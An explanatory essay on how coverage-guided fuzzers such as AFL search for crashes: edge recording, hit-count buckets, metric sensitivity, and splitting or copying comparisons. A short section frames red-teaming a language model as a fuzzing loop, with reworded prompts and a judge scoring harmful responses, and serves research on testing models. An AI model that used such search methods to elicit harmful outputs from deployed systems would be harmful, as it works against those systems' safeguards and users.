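# Why code coverage guides fuzzers, and what language-model behavior lacks

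## How a coverage-guided fuzzer searches

Fuzzing, or fuzz testing, finds faults in software by running a target program on very many generated inputs and watching for failures, most often crashes. The dominant kind of fuzzer today, the coverage-guided fuzzer, records which parts of the target's code each input executes, saves the inputs that execute something new, and makes further inputs from those. One service, OSS-Fuzz, continuously tests more than 1,000 projects, according to *Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* (Ichikawa, 2025). Testers who look for rare harmful responses from language models face a similar search, but they have no obvious counterpart of code coverage to guide it.

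Fuzzing began by accident in 1988, when Barton Miller, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, was working from home over a telephone line during a storm. The storm put stray characters into his commands, and these crashed ordinary programs, including text editors. Miller made the problem a class project. The one student team that succeeded built a tool that sent only random characters. It crashed between 25% and 33% of the UNIX utilities it tested, according to *Introduction to Fuzz Testing* (2025), a University of Wisconsin-Madison textbook chapter that Miller co-wrote. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2019) similarly defines a fuzzer as a program that draws its inputs from a range that includes some the target's developer did not expect.

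### The loop

Most fuzzers now start from a few sample inputs supplied by the tester rather than from random data. These samples form the first corpus, the set of saved inputs, called seeds, from which the fuzzer makes new ones. Before the search begins, the tester usually recompiles the target with instrumentation, added code that records which parts of the program each run executes.

The fuzzer then repeats a short cycle. It picks a seed and mutates it, changing it slightly and more or less at random. *AFL++*, by Fioraldi, Maier and colleagues, lists the mutations in AFL, a fuzzer by Michal Zalewski on which much later work builds. AFL flips bits, adds to numbers, writes in values that often cause trouble (such as −1), inserts and deletes stretches of the input, and sometimes joins two seeds together. The fuzzer runs the target on the mutated seed, and an oracle checks whether the run failed.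 If it did, the fuzzer saves the input for a person to examine. Otherwise, the fuzzer compares the run's coverage with that of all earlier runs, adds the input to the corpus if it covered anything new, and discards it if not.

```
corpus   = sample inputs from the tester
failures = empty list

repeat until time runs out:
    seed  = pick(corpus)
    input = mutate(seed)
    result, coverage = run(target, input)
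    if oracle(result) is FAILURE: add input to failures
    else if is_new(coverage): add input to corpus    # <-- grey-box only
```

Delete the marked line and what remains is a black-box fuzzer. A black-box fuzzer has access only to what goes into the target and what comes out. A grey-box fuzzer also gets some partial information about what happened inside, and in practice this nearly always means coverage. (White-box fuzzers exist too. They analyze the target's code in detail to work out which inputs would take which path, and each input costs them much more.)

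Ichikawa identifies a second difference between the two algorithms. AFL decides how many times to mutate each seed, based partly on the seed's coverage, while the basic black-box algorithm treats all seeds alike. This scheduling can make a search much faster, but a grey-box fuzzer can work without it. A fuzzer that never adds to its corpus, however, can schedule only the tester's original samples.

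Black-box fuzzers do get one kind of feedback, the failures themselves. Manès and colleagues describe an experiment by Householder and Foote, who changed a black-box fuzzer to favor the settings that had found the most bugs per run so far. Over five million runs of the video tool ffmpeg, the modified fuzzer found 85% more distinct crashes. This gain depends on ffmpeg crashing often enough for the bugs-per-run ratios to differ. If a target has not yet crashed, every ratio is zero and the fuzzer has no basis for choosing among settings.

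### Edges and stepping stones

A ten-line program can show what the marked line contributes. The program is simplified from an example in the *Greybox Fuzzing* chapter of The Fuzzing Book, an online textbook, and it crashes only on inputs that begin with "bad!".

```
check(s):
A    if character 1 of s is not "b":
         exit
B    if character 2 of s is not "a":
         exit
C    if character 3 of s is not "d":
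         exit
D    if character 4 of s is not "!":
         exit
E    crash
```

The letters mark blocks of straight-line code, and X can stand for the exit. An edge is a jump from one block to another, so that A→B is an edge and A→X is a different one. Edge coverage is the set of edges that the fuzzer's runs have executed so far. (How a fuzzer records edges, and how it counts repeated ones, makes a practical difference in larger programs.) Starting from the single seed "good", a grey-box fuzzer might build up its corpus like this:

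| Input | Edges executed | New edges |
|---|---|---|
| good | A→X | A→X |
| bo | A→B, B→X | A→B, B→X |
| baof | A→B, B→C, C→X | B→C, C→X |
| bad4u | A→B, B→C, C→D, D→X | C→D, D→X |
| bad! | A→B, B→C, C→D, D→E | D→E |

The first four inputs are the ones that The Fuzzing Book's grey-box fuzzer actually saved in its printed run of 30,000 inputs. It had by then executed four of the program's five statements. A black-box fuzzer with the same seed, the same mutations and the same number of inputs executed two. (The chapter counts statements instead of edges, which for this program comes to the same thing. Its text also suggests that the grey-box fuzzer reached "bad!", but the printed corpus stops one character short.)

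The black-box fuzzer also generated "bo", with the same correct first letter, but discarded it because it caused no crash, and started again from "good". To reach the crash, it would have to get all four characters right in one round of mutation. The grey-box fuzzer could get them one at a time because each saved input kept the characters that were already right.

Inputs such as "bo" and "baof" are stepping stones, meaning inputs that don't cause a failure but make a failure, or another stepping stone, easier to reach. The fuzzer can't recognize stepping stones, so it saves any input that executes a new edge. If `check` had another branch that printed a help message for inputs beginning with "q", the fuzzer would save one of those too, even though it wouldn't help reach a crash. Saving a few useless seeds does little harm as long as the useful ones are also in the corpus.

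Toy programs exaggerate the benefit of coverage guidance, so a measurement on a real program is useful. AFL++'s *Technical “whitepaper” for afl-fuzz*, a description of AFL that AFL++'s maintainers now label as outdated, reports results for GNU patch, a utility that applies lists of edits to files. The starting input, a dummy text file, executed 163 edges. Fuzzing without guidance raised the total to 265. Over a comparable number of cycles, saving each input that executed a new edge raised it to 2,070.

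A second experiment in the same document showed a smaller advantage for guidance. The fuzzer started from a valid list of edits, which already executed 717 edges, and used only simple, systematic mutations. Unguided fuzzing reached 1,409 edges and edge-guided fuzzing reached 1,734. Neither found a crash, but AFL's full method, which also tracks roughly how often each edge runs, found one. The gap was probably narrower largely because the better starting file already passed the first checks, though the change of mutations may have contributed. These are AFL's own figures for a single program, and the large difference in the first experiment is better evidence of how guidance helps from a poor starting file than of how many bugs it finds.

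AFL adds new seeds to its corpus without automatically replacing the old ones, so the search can follow several features of a file format that could never occur together in one file. Some earlier fuzzers instead kept a single input and tried to evolve it toward higher coverage. In AFL's tests, this was not substantially better than fuzzing without guidance.

### Two different decisions about a run

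For each run, the oracle determines whether it failed and, if it did not, the guidance signal determines whether it is still worth building on. The rest of the comparison with language models depends on keeping these two decisions separate.

Fuzzing usually relies on a crude oracle: a run fails if the program crashes or hangs, and otherwise it passes. The University of Wisconsin-Madison chapter points out that a Java compiler that printed the Gettysburg Address in Latin would pass. Developers can make the oracle stricter with sanitizers, added checks that stop the program as soon as it does something unsafe, such as reading memory it has already released. Manès and colleagues explain that sanitizers are needed because a program can overwrite part of its own memory, run to the end and return a wrong result without crashing. A stricter oracle catches more of the failures that the fuzzer produces,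 but it doesn't help the fuzzer choose among harmless inputs.

*Pulling JPEGs out of thin air*, a 2014 post on Zalewski's blog, shows how coverage can guide a fuzzer even when no input causes a failure. Zalewski gave AFL a text file containing the word "hello" and set it to test djpeg, a program that decodes JPEG images. Djpeg rejected the file as not a JPEG. Within about a millisecond, AFL had tried a version whose first byte was 0xff, the value that begins a JPEG file. Djpeg rejected this version too, and neither run was a failure by the oracle's standard, but the second had taken a slightly different path through the code, so AFL saved the input. AFL then mutated this new seed, and one of the mutations had 0xd8 as its second byte, which completes the opening marker of a JPEG. With this input, djpeg went on to its next stage of parsing and reported that the file ended too early.

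AFL saved that input too and continued. After several hundred million executions, which took about six hours on an eight-core machine, it produced a valid image, blank and grey, 3 pixels wide and 784 tall. A valid image is a useful seed even though it isn't a bug, because the code that decodes pictures may contain bugs, and an input that djpeg rejects at the first byte will never execute that code.

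*On Interaction Effects in Greybox Fuzzing* (2025) treats a crashing input as a potential bug, which goes to a human for inspection, and an input with new coverage as "interesting", which goes back into the corpus. Specialists sometimes confuse the two. According to the whitepaper, AFL adds to its queue any input that executes a new edge, but the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Coverage Guided Fuzz Testing with AFL++* (2026) states that it adds only inputs that cause a crash or a hang. If AFL had kept only those inputs, it would have discarded the file beginning with 0xff and gone on mutating "hello".

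### A language model as the target

A language model takes a text, the prompt, and produces another, the response. It handles both as sequences of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model uses all the tokens so far to compute how likely each token in the vocabulary is to come next. For example, after "The capital of France is", " Paris" might get a probability of 0.9, and thousands of other tokens would share the rest. The software around the model then picks one token at random according to these probabilities, a step called sampling, and adds it to the text. The model and software repeat these steps with the longer text until the response is complete. Because the choice of each token is random, the same prompt can produce different responses.

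A language model doesn't crash when it gives instructions for making a poison, so a tester needs an oracle other than crashes. A common choice is a judge, a model or classifier that scores each response, for example from 0 for harmless to 1 for clearly harmful. The tester counts any score above some threshold as a failure. Most of the fuzzing loop stays the same. The tester picks a saved prompt, rewords it, sends it to the model, and has the judge score the response.

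The marked line is harder to apply to language models. Suppose that a model gives a harmful response to one in a million mutated prompts. Nearly every run then ends in a refusal or a harmless answer. If the judge scores all of these at or near zero, the tester cannot tell from the scores which prompts, if any, are a small change away from a failure, just as someone who watches only for crashes cannot tell "good" from "bo". A grey-box fuzzer would check which edges each input reached. The tester of a language model needs another way to decide which prompts to keep when the responses are harmless.

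## Branches as a ready-made division of program behavior

Every `if` in a program sends some inputs one way and the rest another. A grey-box fuzzer uses these existing divisions to choose among harmless inputs. How AFL records these divisions determines which differences between runs it detects.

### How AFL records an edge

When the tester compiles the target, AFL gives each block of code a random number as its label. The target and the fuzzer share a map, a row of 65,536 counters of one byte each. Whenever the target enters a block, the added code performs three steps, which AFL++'s whitepaper gives in roughly this form:

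```
current  = label of this block
map[current XOR previous] += 1
previous = current, shifted right by one bit
```

XOR, or exclusive-or, compares two binary numbers digit by digit and writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. Shifting right by one bit moves every digit one place to the right and drops the last. Since `previous` comes from the block the run has just left, which counter is used depends on both ends of the jump.

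Real labels have 16 binary digits, but four are enough for an example. Suppose a program reads its input in a loop. Block A fetches a character, block B stores it, and the program goes back to A. A's label is 1100 and B's is 1010.

| Jump | Previous label, shifted | Current label | XOR | Counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A→B | 0110 | 1010 | 1100 | 12 |
| B→A | 0101 | 1100 | 1001 | 9 |
| A→A | 0110 | 1100 | 1010 | 10 |
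| B→B | 0101 | 1010 | 1111 | 15 |

Without the shift, A→B and B→A would share a counter, because XOR gives the same result in either order (here 0110, or 6). A block that jumped directly back to itself would always increment counter 0, since any number XORed with itself is 0, so the fuzzer couldn't distinguish such loops. Zalewski (2014), *implementation porn for the morbidly curious*, a message to AFL's users, omits the shift from the code, which therefore has both problems.

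Direction matters because two runs can visit the same blocks in different orders. A fuzzer that records only blocks can't distinguish A→B→C→D→E from A→B→D→C→E, although the second run contains three edges that the first does not. The whitepaper's reason for recording edges is that security flaws more often involve an unexpected jump than merely reaching a new block. In its experiment with GNU patch, a fuzzer guided by blocks reached 1,130 edges, compared with 2,070 for one guided by edges.

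Because the labels are random, two edges can share a counter, and if an earlier input executed one of them, the fuzzer may discard an input that executes the other. The whitepaper estimates that such collisions affect 0.75% of edges in a program with 1,000 branches, 7% with 10,000 and 30% with 50,000. A larger map would have fewer collisions but take longer to read, and the fuzzer has to read the map after every run. It can read the current one in microseconds.

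### Which inputs AFL keeps

After a run, each counter shows how many times the target executed the corresponding edge. AFL sorts these counts into eight buckets: 1, 2, 3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31, 32–127, and 128 or more. It keeps the input if any counter falls into a bucket that no earlier run has produced for that counter. An input that executes an edge for the first time always meets this condition.

In the loop above, the number of characters determines how often A→B executes. If the fuzzer has already tried inputs of one, two, three and five characters, it discards one of six characters, which falls in the same bucket as five, and keeps one of nine. The buckets are narrow at the low end because running a piece of code twice instead of once is more likely to matter than running it 48 times instead of 47. (A one-byte counter also wraps around to zero after 255, so an edge that executes exactly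 256 times appears not to have executed at all. Zalewski accepted this because preventing it would have required extra instructions.)

AFL's rule ignores the overall path through the program. A program with 20 `if` statements in a row has only 40 branch outcomes, but more than a million ways to combine them. A fuzzer that kept every new combination could keep saving inputs almost indefinitely. AFL discards an input that only combines edges it has already seen in a new way, unless the count for one of those edges falls in a new bucket.

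Most of the inputs that AFL saves changed only how many times edges were executed. According to AFL's whitepaper, the corpus for most targets grows to between 1,000 and 10,000 inputs, and only about 10–30% of these were saved for executing a new edge.

### Why branches make useful categories

The target's programmers wrote these branches for their own purposes. Djpeg's check for 0xff was meant to reject files that weren't JPEGs, but it also gave AFL a first step toward building a JPEG. A tester who uses edge coverage doesn't have to describe a goal or guess which kinds of input might cause a failure.

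Many of the divisions programmers make have little to do with faults. In the keynote *Who the Fuzz Cares About Code Coverage?*, Borgolte (2026) gives error-handling code as an example of code that is often uninteresting, yet coverage counts an edge into it as much as any other. The branches of some programs, including language models, also show little about what the programs do with their input.

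The number of divisions is limited. With 65,536 counters and eight buckets for each, the fuzzer can make at most 524,288 different discoveries, and every input it adds to the corpus must contribute at least one. A fuzzer that instead kept any input that made the program print something new would have no such limit. If the program simply repeated its input, this fuzzer would keep every new input without finding any new behavior.

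The coverage record also never shrinks. Once a run has executed an edge, it stays in the record, so the fuzzer never has to give up coverage in one part of the program to gain it in another. Fuzzers on different machines can pool their progress by exchanging inputs, with each keeping the ones that add to its own coverage. Zalewski suggests that if a fuzzer finds no new paths for a week or so, there probably isn't much more to find.

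Most importantly, a run can't trigger a fault in code that it doesn't execute. This is true even when the fault is a missing check, because the run still has to execute the code that the check would have protected. Each new edge therefore brings the fuzzer to code whose faults it could not have triggered before, whether or not anyone suspected them.

### Executing a fault without triggering it

A fuzzer has to execute faulty code to trigger the bug, but executing it is often not enough. In Borgolte's example, a program sets aside space for ten characters and then copies in the whole input without checking its length. Inputs of nine and twelve characters execute the same edges, but the longer one writes past the end of the space. AFL's counts don't distinguish them either, because nine and twelve fall in the same bucket.

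A fuzzer would probably find this fault anyway, because inputs longer than ten characters are easy to produce. But the guidance signal would not have helped it, and a fault that depends on a rarer value might never show up by chance.

Borgolte also discusses a flaw that Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6 found in CGIF, a library for GIF images. CGIF's code relied on compressed data always taking up less space than the original, which is almost always true. An input that triggers the flaw has to contain data that grows when compressed, but it may well follow the same branches as an ordinary image. Borgolte suspects that fuzzers missed the flaw because they lacked a signal about data values. This is his interpretation of Anthropic's account, and he presents no experiment in which a fuzzer with such a signal finds the flaw.

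### How finely to distinguish runs

If edge coverage misses differences that matter, a fuzzer can record more about each run. In *Be Sensitive and Collaborative*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2019) tested how much this helps. They call coverage metric A more sensitive than metric B if A separates every pair of inputs that B separates and, for at least one program, also separates a pair that B does not. Edge coverage, for example, is more sensitive than block coverage.

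Sensitivity matters because a fuzzer usually reaches a crash through a series of intermediate inputs. If the metric is too coarse, the fuzzer discards one of these inputs, just as the black-box fuzzer discarded "bo". If the metric is too fine, the fuzzer saves huge numbers of nearly identical inputs and has little time to mutate each one. In the extreme case, where every input looks new, the metric gives the fuzzer almost no guidance.

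Wang and colleagues added six finer metrics to AFL and compared them with its branch coverage on 221 programs. Of these, 205 came from the Cyber Grand Challenge, a DARPA competition, and security experts had written each one to contain one vulnerability. The researchers ran two copies of the fuzzer with each metric for six hours on each program, and repeated the whole test ten times. The fuzzer crashed 110 of the programs with at least one metric.

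The table shows how many of those 110 programs each metric missed. It also shows how many seeds each metric saved for gif2png, an ordinary image converter from another part of the study. The seed count indicates how finely a metric distinguishes runs.

| What the metric records | Competition programs missed | Seeds saved for gif2png |
|---|---|---|
| Single edges (AFL's branch coverage) | 21 | 1,039 |
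| Sequences of 2 edges | 23 | 804 |
| Sequences of 4 edges | 15 | 1,665 |
| Sequences of 8 edges | 16 | 3,840 |
| Edges, plus which functions were active | 14 | 2,037 |
| Edges, plus memory locations written | 24 | 29,606 |
| Edges, plus memory locations read or written | 33 | 151,008 |

A moderate increase in sensitivity helped, but a very large one hurt. For gif2png, the metric that recorded all memory accesses saved 145 times as many seeds as branch coverage but found three distinct crashes, while branch coverage found four. The results in the middle of the table are less clear. Wang and colleagues report that all four metrics based on edge sequences or active functions crashed more programs than branch coverage, but the two-edge metric is slightly behind in these counts.

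The study also shows that branch coverage can discard inputs that lead to later crashes. Fuzzing with the metric that recorded active functions crashed 13 competition programs that fuzzing with branch coverage did not. The researchers traced the chain of saved inputs behind each of these crashes and found that branch coverage would have discarded at least one input in nine of the chains. Fuzzing with branch coverage crashed six programs that the finer metric missed, but the finer metric would have kept every input in those chains, so the six misses must be due to chance or the burden of extra seeds.

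No metric was best in every test. Even the one that recorded all memory accesses found 301 bugs in `who`, a small utility with thousands of artificially inserted bugs, against 261 for branch coverage, though the researchers ran that test only three times. They also tried using the metrics together. Fourteen copies of the fuzzer, all with branch coverage, crashed 94 competition programs in six hours. Fourteen copies split evenly among the seven metrics crashed 109, or 110 if they shared their saved inputs. Both groups had the same amount of time, so the gain came from varying what counted as new.

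### Testing AFL's own choices

AFL's counts make coverage modestly finer, and Zalewski considered them important. In the GNU patch experiment, adding them to edge coverage raised the number of edges reached from 2,070 to 2,597, but the benefit is much less certain across a wider range of programs.

In *Dissecting American Fuzzy Lop*, Fioraldi, Mantovani and colleagues changed one feature of AFL at a time and compared each altered version with the original. They used FuzzBench, Google's service for comparing fuzzers, with 25 targets known to contain bugs. Each version ran 20 times on each target, for 23 hours each time. A version's score for a target is the median number of bugs it found, as a percentage of the best version's median, and its overall score is the average over all targets.

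In tests of bug finding, AFL scored 88.09 with plain edge coverage and 74.36 with counts. The difference comes from a minority of the targets. Counts did better on six, two of them with statistical significance, and plain edges did better on five, four of them significantly. On a separate set of 22 targets, where the researchers measured the code reached, counts scored slightly higher, 99.63 to 97.99. The researchers conclude that the value of counts depends on the target, and recommend running some fuzzers with counts and some without.

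Their explanation for the bad cases is the flood of similar seeds. With counts, the fuzzer can save up to eight inputs for the same edge, and it may spend its time on these instead of on inputs at the boundary of unexplored code. A second experiment supports this. AFL normally limits the flood by giving priority to a small subset of the corpus that still covers every edge seen so far. When Fioraldi and colleagues removed this priority, the overall score fell from 87.00 to 81.94. On grok, an image decoder, the version without it found two bugs where the others found six. (Scores from different experiments aren't comparable, because each depends on the versions included.)

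Numbering the edges in order eliminated most collisions and raised the score from 89.44 to 96.52, although only two targets improved significantly. Collisions make coverage coarser without helping the search, because edges that share a counter have nothing else in common.

### Newness or a higher score

AFL saves an input if it shows something no earlier run showed, even if it executes very little code. A fuzzer could instead score every input by how much code it executes and save only those that beat the previous best. Suppose the best input so far is a large photograph that executes 500 blocks. A tiny file with a text comment executes only 100, but ten of them are new. AFL would save the tiny file because of those ten blocks, while the scoring fuzzer would discard it and lose the chance to build on them.

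Fioraldi and colleagues compared AFL's novelty rule with a scoring rule that they adapted from another fuzzer, Vuzzer. The score rises with the number of different blocks an input executes and how often it executes them, with a penalty for very long inputs. On their measure of bugs found, the novelty rule achieved 83.32, the scoring rule alone 70.17, and a combination of the two 83.08, so adding the score to the novelty rule brought no overall benefit.

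The scoring rule was nevertheless the best of the three on four targets, and the differences were statistically significant. On one of these, the PHP interpreter, it never reached code that the starting files hadn't already executed, but it was the only version that found any bugs. Fioraldi and colleagues suggest that the bugs were in this early code, behind conditions that were hard to satisfy, and that the other versions moved on to the rest of the program. With almost nothing new to save, the scoring version kept mutating the starting files, much as a black-box fuzzer would. So a search for novelty can lead away from a failure close to the starting inputs.

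The experiment used a score for the amount of code executed, so its results provide little evidence about other kinds of scores, such as one for how close an input came to passing a particular check.

### When a saved input hides a better one

The fuzzer never removes an edge from its record of coverage, so an edge counts as new only for the first input that executes it. Suppose an image decoder fails only if an image's width and height are both very large. The fuzzer has already saved an ordinary small image, and it then produces one with a very large width and a small height, which is one change away from the failure. If the decoder executes the same edges for both images, the fuzzer discards the second one.

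*Novelty Not Found* (2025), by Nico Schiller and colleagues, calls this input shadowing. The researchers fuzzed the same targets several times and found that different runs covered much the same code but executed particular blocks at very different frequencies. Two runs might have similar coverage totals even though one visited a block often, and so tested it with many values, while the other reached it and then rarely returned to it.

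They restart the fuzzer during the search and reset its state, so that other inputs can arrive first. Restarts increased average coverage on the 15 targets they tested, and helped the fuzzer find more bugs and trigger them more reliably. This is a little surprising, since a restart interrupts a search that has already collected many inputs to build on. Presumably the fuzzer can find the early ones again fairly quickly, and gains more from a different selection than it loses from the delay.

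Borgolte describes the underlying problem as greed. The fuzzer chooses what is best for coverage now, but the inputs that best cover the first part of a program may not be the best for reaching the rest. His group's fuzzer, StorFuzz, tries to avoid this by also keeping inputs that store new kinds of values in memory. In the study by Wang and colleagues, recording memory accesses had produced far too many seeds. StorFuzz is more selective: it groups similar values, concentrates on data that stays in memory for a long time, and ignores constants and, where it can recognize them, pointers (the addresses of other data).

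Borgolte reports that StorFuzz found 50 previously unknown bugs in seven projects that OSS-Fuzz was already testing, including the media player VLC and PHP. One of the VLC bugs dated from 2011, and OSS-Fuzz had been testing VLC for more than four years. In another case, OSS-Fuzz executed the faulty code but never brought the program into the state that triggers the bug. The group was evaluating its own tool, but the results show that bugs can survive years of coverage-guided fuzzing, even in code that the fuzzer reaches.

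### Does more coverage mean more bugs?

Researchers also use coverage to compare fuzzers, assuming that a fuzzer that executes more code will find more bugs. Borgolte invokes Goodhart's law, the idea that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it as a target. Higher coverage may have correlated with finding more bugs, but a fuzzer designed to maximize coverage could do so by exploring code where bugs are rare. He quotes Böhme and colleagues (2022), who warn that the fuzzer with the best coverage may not be the best at finding bugs. In the PHP experiment, an extreme example, the only version that found bugs had made no progress in coverage.

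Counting bugs directly also has problems. A target may contain only a few bugs that a fuzzer can reach in a day, and which of them it triggers depends heavily on luck. In one of Fioraldi and colleagues' tests on grok, a modified fuzzer consistently executed more code than the others, but its advantage in bugs varied from run to run. Most of the differences across their study were not statistically significant, even with up to 20 repetitions.

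Borgolte also cites a 2026 study of this problem on FuzzBench by Madadi and colleagues. In the study, a comparison of fuzzers by coverage agreed more closely with a comparison by bugs than a second, independent comparison by bugs did. He thinks this may be a sign that the bug-finding benchmarks are poor.

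## How saved inputs carry a search past hard comparisons

Random changes to an input flip many branches early in a search, but the easy ones soon run out, as Nikolić and Shen (2021) point out in *Refined Grey-Box Fuzzing with Sivo*. The remaining branches often depend on conditions that very few inputs meet, such as a check that a file begins with a specific four-byte number. Getting past such a check depends largely on whether the fuzzer can recognize and save inputs that are partly right.

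### What saving partial progress gains

Suppose that an input must meet k conditions to reach a bug, and that each try has a chance p of meeting any one of them, independently of the others. An event with chance p takes 1/p tries on average. (Call the average E. The fuzzer always makes a first try, and with probability 1 − p it is then back where it started, so E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p.)

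A fuzzer that saves nothing has to meet all k conditions in the same try. If each condition has an independent chance p of being met, the chance of meeting them all is p^k, so the fuzzer needs p^−k tries on average. A fuzzer that meets the conditions in order and saves each success needs an average of 1/p tries per condition, or k/p in total. With three conditions and a 1-in-100 chance for each, saving reduces the average from a million tries to 300.

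The formula k/p applies only if the fuzzer can detect each success. In the "bad!" program, every correct character led to a new edge, so the fuzzer could identify which inputs to keep.

It also assumes that the next mutation will preserve earlier progress. If every mutation replaced the whole input at random, a seed with three correct characters would be no better a starting point than "good", and the average would go back to p^−k. AFL's simple mutations leave most of the seed unchanged, but this isn't enough when two conditions depend on the same bytes. Suppose one check requires the first two bytes to add up to 100, and the next requires the first byte to be 7. A seed that begins with 40 and 60 passes the first check. Changing only the 40 to a 7 would make it fail the first check, so the fuzzer has to change both bytes in the same try.

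Programs with many nested conditions can cause this problem repeatedly. Chen, Liu and Chen (2019) report in *Matryoshka* that fuzzers have difficulty with deeply nested conditions, which are common in image and video decoders, network packet analyzers and checksum tools. Their fuzzer starts from a target condition, finds all the earlier conditions that control whether the program reaches it, and traces data flow to narrow these down.

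Finally, the fuzzer has to pick the saved seed again. This is easy with five seeds and much harder with thousands.

### A four-byte constant

In *Compare coverage for AFL++ QEMU*, Fioraldi (2019) gives the example of a program whose buggy code runs only if a number in the input equals 0xabad1dea. The prefix 0x marks a hexadecimal number, in which every two digits stand for one byte, so this number is four bytes long. A byte has 256 possible values, so four bytes have 256^4, or about 4.3 billion, possible values. A fuzzer that picks all four bytes at random needs that many tries on average, even if it changes only those bytes. At 1,000 runs a second, this takes about 50 days.

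Now suppose the program checks the four bytes one after another. The input is 100 bytes long, and each try replaces one randomly chosen byte with a random value. The chance of choosing the right position is 1/100 and the chance of choosing the right value is 1/256, so matching each byte takes 25,600 tries on average. Matching all four takes 102,400 tries, or less than two minutes, and no one has to tell the fuzzer where the bytes are.

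Plain edge coverage does not provide this advantage when the program compares all four bytes at once. Processors can do this in a single instruction, and the edge that follows shows only whether all four bytes matched. An input containing 0xabad1deb differs from the right one by a single bit, but it takes the same edge as an input containing four zero bytes, so the fuzzer discards it. The formula then has only one condition, with a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of being met.

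Mutating one byte at a time would then be worse than redrawing all four. If the seed has several wrong bytes, no single change can correct them all, and the fuzzer would not save an input for correcting only one.

### Picking the right seed from a large corpus

The figure of 102,400 tries also assumes that every try starts from the seed with the most correct bytes. If the corpus contains N seeds and the fuzzer picks them equally often, one try in N starts from that seed, so the average number of tries rises from k/p to kN/p.

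| Seeds in the corpus | Average tries | Time at 1,000 runs a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102,400 | 1.7 minutes |
| 1,000 | 102 million | 28 hours |
| 10,000 | 1.02 billion | 12 days |
| 42,000 | 4.3 billion | 50 days |

AFL's corpus typically grows to between 1,000 and 10,000 seeds, so much of the advantage could disappear in practice. With about 42,000 seeds, saving progress would be no faster than guessing all four bytes at once.

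The calculation is somewhat pessimistic. When the fuzzer mutates an advanced seed and saves the result for some other reason, the new seed usually keeps the correct bytes and is just as good a starting point. Fuzzers also don't have to pick seeds equally often. Fioraldi and colleagues' paper on AFL++ describes one schedule that favors the newest seeds and another that favors seeds that reach edges few others do. A seed that has just passed another step of a difficult check is likely to benefit from both.

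### Splitting a comparison into bytes

The most direct remedy is to turn a single comparison into several smaller ones. In 2016 a developer with the nickname laf-intel released a tool that does this while the target is being compiled. The announcement, *Circumventing Fuzzing Roadblocks with Compiler Transformations*, explains that the rewritten code lets AFL work out the constant on its own. For Fioraldi's example, the result looks roughly like this:

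```
if byte 1 of the number is 0xab:
    if byte 2 is 0xad:
        if byte 3 is 0x1d:
            if byte 4 is 0xea:
                buggy code
```

The program does the same thing as before, but it now has a branch for each of the four bytes. AFL can therefore use its ordinary novelty rule to save an input after each correct byte.

Comparisons for order take more steps. According to Fioraldi and colleagues, the tool first rewrites "greater than or equal to" as separate checks for "greater than" and "equal to". It then replaces each signed comparison with a check of the signs and an unsigned comparison. Finally, it splits every unsigned comparison of two, four or eight bytes into single-byte comparisons. It can also split a comparison of two strings if one of them is known at compile time. AFL++ still offers these transformations, according to its *README.laf-intel.md*, but the tester has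 to turn them on.

Testers often have only the compiled program, so they can't rewrite its source code. Fioraldi developed CompCov for such cases, adapting a technique from Google's Project Zero. CompCov leaves the comparison as it is and adds a routine that compares the same two values byte by byte. The routine increments one counter in AFL's map if the lowest byte matches, another if the lowest two match, and a third if the lowest three match. A full match needs no fourth counter because it already produces a different edge. For strings, the routine increments a counter for each matching character from the start.

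The fuzzer Steelix also tracks partial matches inside comparisons. Its results on LAVA-M, a set of four small utilities with artificially inserted bugs, suggest how much this can help. *Angora* (Chen and Chen, 2018) reports that Steelix found 43 of the 44 listed bugs in `base64`, while AFL found none. In `uniq`, however, Steelix found seven bugs and AFL found nine. Steelix's developers ran the Steelix tests, and Chen and Chen ran the AFL tests, so the conditions were not identical.

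Splitting makes progress visible, but it also adds seeds, which must share the fuzzer's time. When Fioraldi tested CompCov on the image library libpng for almost 15 hours, the corpus doubled. He did not think the growth was out of control, but he warned that CompCov might make no difference on other targets, or might slow the fuzzer down. LibFuzzer, another coverage-guided fuzzer, has a mode that distinguishes partial matches by bits instead of bytes. Fioraldi and colleagues report that this mode can save so many inputs that it does worse than LibFuzzer's normal mode on some targets.

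The tool also has to recognize a comparison before splitting it. Aschermann, Schumilo and colleagues (2019) found in *REDQUEEN* that laf-intel's version split calls to the standard comparison functions `strcmp` and `memcmp`, but not to `strncmp`, which compares only a limited number of characters. The archive utility `ar` uses `strncmp` to check how a file begins, so the tool didn't help AFL pass that check.

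### Copying the compared value into the input

Programs often compare parts of the input without having changed them much. RedQueen, the fuzzer by Aschermann and colleagues, uses this to avoid searching for a constant one byte at a time. It reads both values in a comparison, and may find one of them in the input and be able to replace it with the other.

Suppose the seed is "TestSeedInput" and the program checks whether its first eight characters are "MAGICHDR". RedQueen runs the seed once, pausing at each comparison to record the two values. It finds that the program compared "TestSeed" with "MAGICHDR". (Many processors store the lowest byte of a number first, so RedQueen records both strings backwards and has to reverse them.) It replaces "TestSeed" in the input and runs "MAGICHDRInput", which passes the check.

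The program may be testing for equality or for order, so RedQueen also tries values one higher and one lower than the constant. It tries several common encodings as well, because the program may have converted the input before comparing it, for example from decimal digits to a number.

A recorded value can also appear in many places in the input. The smallest valid image of an ext4 file system is 64 kilobytes long and consists mostly of zeros. If the program compares one of those zeros with a constant, there are more than 60,000 places where the fuzzer could write the constant. To narrow these down, RedQueen copies the input and replaces as many bytes as possible with random values without changing the path the program takes. It then records the comparisons again and considers only positions where the compared value occurs in both versions, which typically leaves far fewer.

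Pausing at every comparison can make a run 50 times slower, but RedQueen does this only when it starts work on a new seed.

This method reduces the number of tries without requiring any partial matches. The program contains the value the input must match, and the fuzzer only has to work out where in the input to put it. The fuzzer still needs a corpus, because the input that passes this check becomes the starting point for the next one.

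Aschermann and colleagues measured how many inputs with new coverage each kind of mutation produced per minute. On `readelf`, which displays information about program files, copying compared values produced 76.5 a minute, AFL's systematic mutations 8.8, and its random mutations 10.2. Copying was the most productive method on six of the eight utilities tested, and random mutations did better on the other two.

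Fioraldi and colleagues later added a version of the method to AFL++. In their tests on libpcap, a library for capturing network traffic, only the configurations that used the method reached code deep in the program.

### Measuring the distance to the other branch

A fuzzer can also measure branch distance, which is how far a comparison was from going the other way. For a branch that requires x to equal 5, Nikolić and Shen use the distance |x − 5|. An input with x = 8 has distance 3 and one with x = 100 has distance 95, even though both fail the check and take the same edge.

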